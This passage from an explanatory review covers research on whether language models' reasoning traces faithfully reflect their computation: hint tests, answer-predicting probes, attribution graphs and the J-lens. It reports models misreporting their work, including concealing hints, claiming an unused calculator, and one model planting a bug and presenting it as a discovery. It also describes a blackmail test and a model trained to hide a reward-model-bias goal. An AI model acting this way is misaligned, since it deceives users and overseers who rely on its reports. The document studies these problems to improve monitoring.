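| Grading system | 80.6% | 77.7% |

Young also reports 74.4 per cent for the phrase search alone, but this figure is inconsistent with the phrase-search rates listed for the five hints, which average about 82 per cent when weighted by the number of cases. The figures for the other two methods are consistent.

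Most of the disagreement comes from traces like one Young gives as a typical example, which mentions that the professor favoured B, claims to have analysed the chemistry carefully, and ends with "I also arrive at B". The phrase search counts this trace as faithful because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because it presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. For the professor hint, 883 traces were counted as faithful by the phrase search and unfaithful by Sonnet, and only two were the reverse.

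Young considers both readings defensible, but they answer different questions. Every trace in the set comes from a model that gave another answer when no professor was involved, so "I also arrive at B" is probably a poor account of how the model reached B. Sonnet's verdict is therefore the better one for judging whether the trace is a good report. The first sentence is enough for a monitor that only needs a warning that a professor's opinion was involved.

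The models' ranking also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 by phrase search and panel, with 98.9 per cent, but seventh by Sonnet's verdicts, with 68.3 per cent. OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across the two methods, which seems inconsistent with these shifts. No human labelled the traces, so the data can't show which method is more accurate.

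DeepSeek-R1 therefore has three published scores: 39, 74.8 and 94.8 per cent. The last two come from the same traces.

### The trace and the final answer

Most users read the final answer, and many never see the trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer and searched the trace and the final answer separately for hint-related words. These words appeared only in the trace in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both texts in 32.4 per cent, in neither in 11.8 per cent, and only in the answer in 0.5 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used them in 93 per cent of its traces and in none of its 819 answers.

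The word lists make the exact figures unreliable. They include "consistent", "source", "evaluation" and "pattern", which are common in ordinary reasoning. A trace of several thousand tokens is much more likely than a short answer to contain one by accident, so the search probably exaggerates the gap. Young calls keyword matching conservative because it misses paraphrases, but it can also count words that have nothing to do with the hint.

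The results for GPT-OSS-120B are so lopsided that some of the gap must be real. Young says that models suppress in their answers what they recognise in their traces. A simpler explanation is that training teaches models to give tidy answers that leave out most of the working, including any hints. Either way, a person who reads only the answer will miss many influences that appear in the trace.

### Is an incomplete trace unfaithful?

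Zaman and Srivastava distinguish completeness from faithfulness and object to calling a trace unfaithful merely because it omits the hint. To test whether such traces have any real connection to the answer, they gave three small models hints in the form of a professor's opinion, metadata or black squares. When the models switched their answers, at least 80 per cent of the traces counted as unfaithful under the usual rule.

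Many of these traces still affected the answer. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the trace with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one. They also trained models to forget one step of the reasoning at a time, then checked whether this changed the answer the model gave without any trace. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the traces they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it.

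Their second argument uses a new measure, faithful@k. If a model leaves out the hint merely because a short text can't include everything, they reason, then some of its other traces for the same question should include it. They generated 128 traces per question and kept the n traces that ended in the hinted answer. If c of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly drawn traces mentions it is

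faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces out of n. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. The other two small models stayed below 0.5, and with metadata or black squares the measure hardly rose for any of the three. A larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, improved with all three hints, though most with the professor.

A model can have a high faithful@16 even if few of its traces mention the hint. If 40 traces end in the hinted answer and five of them mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.125 and faithful@16 is 0.94. A user who reads one of these traces has a one-in-eight chance of learning about the hint.

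Zaman and Srivastava also treat the steady rise of faithful@k with k as a sign of incompleteness. But faithful@k can't fall as k grows, and it must rise if some traces mention the hint and others don't, whatever the cause. They argue that chance mentions would make the curves for all hints grow similarly, whereas the curves differ and the one for metadata is almost flat. But the metadata curve would also be flat if models almost never mentioned that hint. The measure therefore doesn't explain why these models usually leave out a professor's opinion, though it does show that they can mention it.

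The researchers blame "tight token limits" in their abstract, but their experiment gave the models more attempts without giving them more tokens for each one. Anthropic's finding that unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones also suggests that the limits were not the problem. The researchers disclose that the model judging whether a trace mentioned the hint had a precision of 36 per cent and a recall of 31 per cent against their own annotations. Most of the mentions it reported were therefore false, and it missed most of the real ones. They repeated the dots and forgetting tests on traces that contained no hint words and got the same outcome. That check doesn't resolve the problem for faithful@k, where 16 traces give the judge 16 chances to report a mention that isn't there.

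Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. To measure the direct route, they added the hint to the question but kept the trace the model had written without it. To measure the route through the trace, they removed the hint from the question and inserted the trace the model had written after seeing it. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither change, 0.30 with only the hint added, and 0.45 with only the trace replaced. The direct effect is then 0.20, and the effect through the trace is 0.35.

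The professor hint's effect through the trace was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. The direct effect generally dominated with metadata, which states the answer, while the effect through the trace generally dominated with black squares. Qwen3-32B was an exception, because its traces made the hinted answer less likely with metadata.

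This is good evidence that the traces helped produce the answers, but it does not make them good explanations, because a rationalisation can also influence the answer that follows it. In the earlier example of the two metals, the false sentence about tin may have helped produce the answer, but it would still mislead a reader about why the model argued for tin.

How much the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A chemistry teacher looking for the faulty step can find it in the trace. An examiner who wants to know whether a candidate model used a leaked answer key learns nothing from a trace that leaves this out, even if everything else in it is correct. Calling the trace "incomplete" rather than "unfaithful" is more accurate, but it doesn't make the trace more useful to the examiner. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test usefully measures whether a model reports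 a known influence, which is what the examiner needs to measure. They are right that it shouldn't serve as a general score for faithfulness.

### Hints that take work to use

All the hints so far were easy to use because the model only had to copy a letter. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, and that models might have to reveal their reasoning on harder tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested a version of this idea in August 2025. It gave models questions they could not feasibly answer without a clue, and made some of the clues difficult to use.

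For example, instead of naming option C, a prompt could state that the correct option's place in the list equals the number of primes between 240 and 260. There are three (241, 251 and 257), so the answer is C. A model that has to work this out in writing will include a search for primes in its chain of thought, even if the question is about medieval law. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using one.

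METR's standard is easier to meet than Anthropic's because a monitor only has to be able to work out from the trace that the model used the hint, even if the model never mentions it. That is often enough for safety monitoring, which makes METR's result more encouraging without contradicting Anthropic's earlier one.

A trace can leave out an influence on the answer even when the task is hard. In the medical cases of Bürger and colleagues, models needed to write out many steps to reach the diagnosis, but the traces almost never mentioned the influence of the patient's sex, which took no steps to use. Traces seem to be informative about an influence when the model needs to write in order to use it. This would also fit Anthropic's lower scores on harder questions, where the hint was just as easy to copy and the model had more reason to rely on it.

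### What a score of 25 per cent supports

Given Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on these hints, a trace that doesn't mention an influence is weak evidence that the influence was absent. Suppose hints determine half of the answers that a monitor reads, and the model never reports relying on a hint it didn't use. If the model mentions a quarter of the hints it uses, an answer whose trace mentions no hint still has a 43 per cent chance of having depended on one, only slightly below the 50 per cent chance before the monitor read the trace. If the model mentions 90 per cent of them, that chance drops to 9 per cent. In either case, a trace that mentions relying on a hint is strong evidence that the model used it.

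The score covers only runs in which a planted hint changed the answer. It does not mean that 75 per cent of Claude's traces are false, or that Claude leaves three quarters of its reasoning unwritten. In the worked example above, a corrected score of 25 per cent came from 100 questions, and in 54 of them the model never chose the hinted option. An ordinary prompt may contain no hint, or may contain influences that a model is much more or much less likely to mention than a professor's opinion.

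The score also does not show that models intend to conceal hints. The experiment measured omission, although Anthropic writes that reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes". Models also omit hints that have no visible effect. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (2025), Meek, Sprejer and colleagues looked at cases where a model kept its correct answer despite a misleading cue, which made up 67 to 76 per cent of the total. Many models failed to mention the cue in these cases too. The researchers call this hidden unfaithfulness, although a cue that changed nothing arguably does not belong in an account of how the model reached its answer. If models often leave out cues whether or not they follow them, a habit of writing only about the subject of the question would explain much of the omission.

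## Probes that find the answer before the text reaches it

The hint experiments compare a trace with something researchers planted in the prompt. With a probe, researchers can instead compare the trace with the model's activations at any point while the model is writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to track when a model's final answer becomes predictable. On easy questions, they could often predict it before the model had written any reasoning. They call the text that follows "performative" because it reads as if the model were still deciding, although the activations already point to one answer.

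### Three ways to predict the final answer

The study covers two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. The easier set, MMLU-Redux, is a checked version of the MMLU exam questions, many of which need only recall. The harder set, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 questions from GPQA.

To train the probes, the researchers had each model answer MMLU questions in full and stored its activations at every token. They then cut these records at random points and trained a probe to predict, from the activations before the cut, which option the model would eventually choose, whether or not it was correct. They could then use the probe to estimate the probability of each option at each point in a new trace.

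A probe that saw only one token's activations barely worked, with 32 per cent accuracy where guessing gives about 25. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which takes a weighted average over all the tokens so far. If hᵢ stands for the activations at token i, the simplest form of such a probe is

p = softmax(W · Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ), with aᵢ proportional to exp(q · hᵢ)

Training determines q, which sets how much each token counts, and W, which turns the weighted average into a score for each option. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The best probe predicted R1's final answer on new MMLU questions 88 per cent of the time, averaged over all positions in a trace.

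The researchers compared the probe with forced answering, the truncation test that Lanham and colleagues used in 2023, and with a monitor that was given only the text. The monitor was another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They instructed it not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text did not yet lean towards an option.

### Recall questions and science questions

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA, all three started much lower and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise the difference by comparing how fast the methods improve. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 75 to 95 per cent over a trace, and the monitor's from 30 to 95. The monitor gains 45 points more than the probe, so the measure is about 0.45. The measure is zero if both improve at the same rate.

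The researchers also tried stopping the model once the probe reached a set confidence (95 per cent for R1) and taking the probe's prediction as the answer. The savings below come from *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work.

| Model and questions | Difference in improvement, probe against monitor | Tokens saved by stopping early | Share of original accuracy kept |
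|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The paper's abstract gives a saving of up to 80 per cent on MMLU, but its results section reports 68 per cent at the 95 per cent threshold. R1's apparent accuracy gain on GPQA is about one question.

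Boppana and colleagues conclude that the models genuinely reason on hard questions and only perform reasoning on easy ones. This fits R1 better than GPT-OSS, which still shows about half its MMLU gap on GPQA. The probes were also less accurate on GPQA (68 per cent for R1 and 51 per cent for GPT-OSS) because the researchers had trained them only on MMLU, and a weaker probe will find fewer early answers. But forced answering, which doesn't have this problem, shows the same contrast between MMLU and GPQA.

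The monitor's instructions probably explain some of the gap, since they included the advice that it was "better to be cautious" than to guess too early. But the instructions were the same for both sets of questions, so they can't easily explain why the gap was so much larger on MMLU.

The results also varied with model size. The researchers repeated the MMLU test on smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Small models may have to work out answers that large models can recall, which agrees with the 2023 finding that larger models needed their written reasoning less often.

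### Where the text changes course

If a trace contains "wait, let me reconsider" while the probe's confidence stays above 90 per cent throughout, the doubt in the text looks fake. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark the steps that contained backtracking, a stated sudden insight or a reconsideration. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or more from start to finish. Gemini marked about one step in 50 in these traces, compared with one in 22 in the rest. The ratio was similar for GPT-OSS.

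The abstract says such changes occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts, but the figures show only that they were about twice as common in the less confident traces. R1 still wrote some expressions of doubt when the probe had detected none. Difficulty could also explain the pattern, since a hard question may both lower the probe's confidence and lead R1 to write more second thoughts.

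Within single traces, reconsiderations did not consistently follow large shifts in the probe's reading. When R1 answered MMLU questions, a reconsideration was twice as likely in the ten steps after such a shift as at other times. This did not hold on GPQA, and the results depended on the window length and shift size the researchers chose. They do not claim to know whether a "wait" in the text usually follows a change in the activations or helps to cause one.

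### Whether the probe does the work itself

Researchers usually check whether a probe has learned to solve the questions itself with a control task. They keep the activations, replace the real labels with arbitrary ones, and see how well the same kind of probe learns them. If it learns the arbitrary labels nearly as well as the real ones, its success with the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

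Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels and found that it predicted R1's answers on new questions only 28 per cent of the time. This is a weak control, because random labels contain no information about the model's answers, so even a very powerful probe would fail. The differences between layers are better evidence that the probes were reading the model's answer rather than solving the questions themselves. In R1, probes could read the answer from about the 20th layer upwards but not from lower layers, although those also carry information about the question. A probe that solved the questions itself would probably have had some success there too. For GPT-OSS, probes had some success even in the first few layers, so the evidence is less clear.

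A probe may also succeed by detecting something simpler than its label suggests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and trained a small probe to predict whether the intermediate answer in each part was correct. The probe's score is how often it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the probe scored 0.84 for an 8-billion-parameter version of R1. Using the probe to stop that model early cut the tokens it wrote by 24 per cent and lowered accuracy from 88.6 to 88.2 per cent.

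The probe may partly be detecting how hard the problem is, although the paper's title says that the models "know" when they are right. Answers to easy problems are more often correct, so a probe that detected only difficulty would also score above 0.5. A probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on school mathematics scored 0.56 when tested on logic puzzles, compared with 0.67 for one trained on logic puzzles.

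They also report that the probe could predict correctness before the model had written the answer. Its accuracy was 65 per cent a tenth of the way through a part and 79 per cent at best. But about 77 per cent of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct, so a rule that always predicted "correct" would do about as well. The ranking score of 0.84 is much better evidence that the activations contain useful information, though it applies to the end of each part.

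### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, researchers have to change the model's activations. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, with a model they had trained on a number puzzle, which checked its own answers in a fixed format. Disabling as few as three attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, could stop the model from checking its answers.

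Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, moved activations from one run of a model to another. In the first run, the model solved a school mathematics problem step by step. In the second, the prompt asked for only the final number. The researchers replaced the activations at the last token of the second prompt with those from a single token of the first run, then let the model continue. Without a swap, Llama 3.1 8B got 8.7 per cent of the problems right when it answered directly. At least one swap led to a correct answer for 99.5 per cent of all the problems, including 205 of the 211 that the model had got wrong when it reasoned step by step.

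However, the researchers tried a great many swaps. In a sample of 100 problems, about 650 swaps succeeded per problem, which implies more than 2,000 attempts at each. After a swap, the model was right 62.5 per cent of the time when it wrote out full working, but only 10.8 per cent of the time when it gave just a number, which is hardly better than with no swap.

So the activations seldom supplied a finished answer. More often, they led the model to work through the problem in writing, despite the instruction not to, and reach the solution that way. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45 per cent more pears. The original trace multiplied 200 by 0.145 and got 29 pears. After a swap, the model added 45 per cent of 200 to 200, which gave 290 pears and the correct total of 490 pieces of fruit. This looks more like a successful second attempt than a solution already present in the first.

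Mehrafarin and colleagues also replaced the activations with random ones of the same size, and only 20.7 per cent of the previously successful swaps still worked. So the content of the activations matters, but it could be little more than a tendency to write out steps. Taking activations from a trace about a different problem would help show whether the content is specific to the problem. Swaps from the first quarter of a trace worked best, which also suggests that they transferred a way of approaching the problem more than a result.

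### When a model commits to an answer

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when an answer appeared internally with when it appeared in the text, across nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer and doesn't require training a probe. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 0.3, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. Internal commitment and the text agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps.

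This method tracks the correct answer, which may not be the answer the model eventually gives. If the model is going to answer wrongly, both signals can stay off throughout, and the method counts that as agreement.

Li and colleagues classify 58 per cent of the mismatches as "confabulated steps" and interpret them as text that continues after the model has settled. But the category covers any step where the two signals disagree and the internal one barely moves, including steps where the text has already mentioned the correct answer and the internal signal stays low. An estimated 85 per cent of the confabulated steps came from traces where the internal signal did not reach the answer at least two steps before the text. The 58 per cent therefore does not measure how often models keep writing after they have settled. A closer analysis of 314 traces did find many steps that fit the researchers'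 description, with the correct answer's probability averaging 0.85 and the committed answer never changing.

They also tested whether the internal signal affects the output. If h is the activations at one layer and d the direction, with length 1, that corresponds to the answer's token, they replaced h with

h − α(h · d)d

Setting α = 1 removes the part of the activations h that points towards the answer, while α = 10 reverses that part and makes it nine times as strong. The researchers tried values of 1, 3, 5 and 10, and reported whichever changed the answer's probability most. In the most affected case, 11 of 20 answers switched between right and wrong. But at the higher values the output sometimes became repeated fragments of the answer word, so some of the effect may come from general damage to the model.

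The checks in the four main studies differ a good deal:

| Study | Check on the reading | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | Random labels, single-token probe | Cut the text short |
| Zhang and colleagues | Other datasets, a model without reasoning training | Cut the text short |
| Mehrafarin and colleagues | Random activations of the same size | Moved activations between runs |
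| Li and colleagues | Two other methods of reading activations | Changed activations, cut and replaced text |

### What would make the text a performance

The later text can be a performance only if the answer was settled before the model wrote it, and a confident probe doesn't establish that. In one example from Boppana and colleagues, the question was what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe reached 90 per cent confidence in an option that followed the rules of Python 2. At step 38, the differences between the versions came up in the trace, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another option. Anyone who had stopped the model at 90 per cent, assuming the rest would be performance, would have missed the correction. The 215 traces in which confidence never fell can be called settled only because the researchers saw how they ended.

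The text would also have to make no difference to the answer. Forced answering gives some evidence of this on easy questions, where the model usually chooses the same option without the rest of its trace. In a more direct test, Li and colleagues replaced the text of confabulated steps, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Replacing other steps lowered it more. This is the best evidence that some of the passages models write don't affect the result.

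Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from written reasoning. For GPT-OSS-120B, this changed 0.3 per cent of answers when the model judged whether a film review was positive or negative, and 10.9 per cent on school mathematics. For two smaller versions of R1, it changed more than 90 per cent of the mathematics answers. Some of the paper's other figures suggest a fault in the scoring. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, recovered its answer from a single sentence only 1.6 per cent of the time on the film reviews, where guessing between two options should succeed about half the time. The low rates for GPT-OSS agree with the probe results on easy questions, but the remaining sentences may have made up for the missing one.

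Finally, the text would have to give a false impression of what the model is doing. The clearest example is a history question about the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence was over 90 per cent from the start, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. But the prompt had told it to "analyze the question step by step", and a person who followed that instruction would also discuss options they had already ruled out.

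Goodfire says that it does not use "performative" to imply deception, and that a model rewarded only for accuracy may do well to keep reasoning even when it is confident. Someone who adds up a bill a second time and gets the same total has still checked it. "Redundant" would be a better word for most of this text, since the experiments show that it often leaves the answer unchanged, not that the model writes it to impress a reader.

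## Tracing internal computation and putting it into words

A probe may reveal which option a model will choose, but not how the model makes that choice. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the company. They compared those steps with what the model wrote about its own working.

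### Two routes to 95

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it appears to run two calculations in parallel. One estimates the total as near 92 by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Together, these results give 95.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got its answer. It wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, as schools teach. But when the researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same two routes as before. They suggest that training shaped the model's adding directly, while the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written.

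The two accounts overlap, since both use 6 + 9 to get the final 5. The model gave its explanation after the answer, in reply to a second question, so it wasn't a chain of thought. If the model had written out the carrying first, it might have used the written digits. The example shows that a model can misdescribe a calculation it has already done, but it is weaker evidence about text that comes before an answer.

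The model also uses the last-digit route outside plain sums. The internal component for 6 + 9 was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

### Building an attribution graph

The researchers found these routes with an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most take part in many unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a replacement for part of the network. The replacement imitates the original using 30 million "features". Few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can recognise. The researchers labelled features by looking at passages that activated them.

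For each prompt, the researchers ran the replacement model and added correction terms wherever its activations differed from the original model's. They copied the original's attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier position in the text. They then calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the other features and the output. They drew the results as a graph, with features as points and influences as arrows, then removed the weak influences and grouped related features by hand. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the tools on an 18-layer model.

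For example, the model completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". Another arrow goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Some of their other checks had to agree with the graph, because they measured effects before a chosen layer and the method holds activations fixed up to that layer. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

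The researchers say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, and they published only a selection of the cases. Because the replacement model copies the original model's attention patterns, the graph can't explain why the model attended to one part of the prompt and not another.

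### Three written solutions

The same paper compares three examples of a model's written reasoning with the computation behind them. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph indicates that it computed the square root of 64, which matches what it wrote for this step.

The other two problems required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. In one solution, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, which suggests the model guessed, though the researchers can't rule out a calculation their method missed.

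In the other, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the graph indicates that it worked backward, dividing 4 by 5 and writing the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the written working changed to reach the new one. The same change did not affect the square root, which the model always computed correctly.

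A reader would have trouble spotting this. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.76, so someone who checked the step might accept 0.8 as a rounded value. The graph adds to the earlier hint experiments by showing that the hint determined an intermediate value, which the model then presented as the result of a calculation.

The evidence still consists of three examples, and the researchers already had a clear idea of what they would find. They don't know why the model used the hint, since that depends on the attention patterns. An auditor who didn't already suspect the hint would have a much harder job.

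### Reading single words from activations

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried a method that needs no hand-made labels. They looked for the words that a given set of activations makes a model more likely to write, immediately or later. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

If h is the activations at some layer and h_final the activations at the last layer, the method starts from

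J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The derivative measures how much a small change in h would affect the last layer, at the same position or any later one. The researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts, so J reflects an activation's usual effect rather than its effect in one text. They passed Jh through the model's ordinary output step to get a ranked list of words. They call this the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The logit lens, which Li and colleagues used, is the same procedure without J, and it works less well in early layers, where the model represents information differently.

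When Claude Opus 4.5 completed "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the top-ranked number was first 21, then 42 in later layers, and finally 49. The model computed all three within one forward pass but wrote only 49, so someone reading the text would not see the intermediate steps.

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the activations, and typically only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that a few of these directions can combine to form. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activations, so a list of words from the J-lens leaves out most of what the activations contain.

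To test whether the model uses these words, the researchers swapped one for another. If an activation contains 5 units of the "spider" direction and 1 of "ant", the swap changes these to 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

| Task | Change to the activations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Think of a sport, then name it | "Soccer" to "Rugby" | The model named rugby |
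| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | "spider" to "ant" | 8 became 6 |
| Give the capital, language and continent of France | "France" to "China" | All three answers changed to match China |
| Name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | "Spanish" to "French" | García Márquez became Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | "Spanish" to "French" | The model carried on in Spanish |

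The swaps often failed. On 50 questions with a hidden middle step, like the one about the spider, the new answer ranked first 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. In the test that included the France questions, 76 of 192 swaps worked. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Country names worked best and number words worst. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or in directions that don't match the words for them.

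A better test of whether the J-space matters is to compare it with the rest of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues represented each hidden middle step without using the J-lens, then split that representation into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. Swapping the part inside changed the answer as predicted 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the part outside, which was much larger, did so 28 per cent of the time. That fell to 6 per cent when the researchers also stopped the swap from affecting the J-space. This is good evidence that the model relies on the J-space for these middle steps.

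They also removed the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. The strongest version of this removal cut accuracy almost to zero on questions with a hidden middle step, but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. Anthropic's summary said that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which overstates the result because the model still answered the exam questions almost as well as before.

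Removing the J-space hurt the model's performance on school mathematics much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers think the written steps do some of the work that the J-space would otherwise do. This supports the view that a chain of thought serves as working memory.

### The comparison with a global workspace

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can use. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space works similarly. The model can report its contents, reason with them and use them for many tasks, but much routine processing does not use them. The model can also bring a word into the J-space on request. When asked to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting,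 it copied the sentence, and "orange" was first on the J-lens's list.

The researchers defined the J-space by its effect on what the model writes, so its link with reporting partly follows from the definition. Its links with reasoning and flexible use are more informative, because the definition didn't guarantee them.

Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. The J-space has no dedicated cells, and a forward pass has no loops that could sustain a thought. They also point out that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events.

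Two of Dehaene and Naccache's objections preceded, and may have prompted, further experiments. They thought 25 active concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory. In later tests with lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer. They also wanted evidence of "ignition", the sudden switch by which a stimulus enters human awareness. When the researchers then gave the model blends of two country names, early layers represented the blend roughly in proportion, while layers from about a third of the way up switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the results point towards a system with limited capacity, but don't think its limits are necessarily like the brain's.

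How much the likeness matters depends on the theory of consciousness. For Dehaene and Naccache, being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace, so a machine with the right functions could be conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology has no reason to be persuaded by the same results. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't settle the question.

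When the researchers removed J-space contents while Claude described its stream of consciousness, the descriptions became detached and mechanical. The same thing happened when Claude described the feelings of a person opening a letter. The J-space seems to support writing about experience in general, so the result doesn't show that Claude's reports about itself are accurate.

### Readings from a developer's audits

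Anthropic has also used the J-lens to look for concealed behaviour in its own models. In one test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" was among the top words from the J-lens when the model changed course, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception.

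In another case, which is harder to interpret, a tool returned a wrong value and the model replaced it with the correct one without telling the user. The word "hiding" appeared in the readings before the tool had returned the wrong value, when there was nothing yet to hide. The researchers attribute the word to the instructions, which described the model's tool calls as private. An auditor who saw only the word could easily have concluded that the model intended to hide the replacement.

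Interventions can help with this problem. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings, and the model often wrote that it was probably being tested. After the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the model mentioned a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. The directions therefore affected its behaviour, although it still declined in most runs.

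Models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a hidden goal provide another check, because the researchers know what the goal is. One such model had learned to give answers that suit the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal this. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words even on unrelated questions, but never among those of a comparison model without the goal.

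Lindsey and colleagues had earlier used attribution graphs to study a model with the same hidden goal. A feature they associated with these biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, and they concluded that the model was "thinking" about the biases all the time. The graphs suggest that the feature's influence on the model's answers varied. Suppressing it and related features cut the chance that the model would add a verse about the poem itself, one of its bias-pleasing habits, from about 48 to 12 per cent. But when the model recommended adding chocolate to soup, most of the influence came from features for ordinary cooking. Training seems to have produced both a simple habit of mentioning chocolate and a more general tendency to please.

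Training can also change what the J-lens finds. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about its principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more prominent in the J-lens readings even when nobody interrupted. On a test of whether the model would admit to having faked a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, then rose to 0.22 when the researchers removed the directions for these words. The words appeared alongside better behaviour in this case, but they may not always do so, and a developer who trains a model this way should be careful about citing them as evidence of honesty.

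The researchers don't claim that the J-lens would catch every harmful plan. A well-practised behaviour might bypass the J-space, as routine text prediction does. The list also consists of single tokens and doesn't show how they relate. If it contains "user", "trick" and "avoid", the model might be planning to trick the user or to avoid doing so.

### Descriptions in whole sentences

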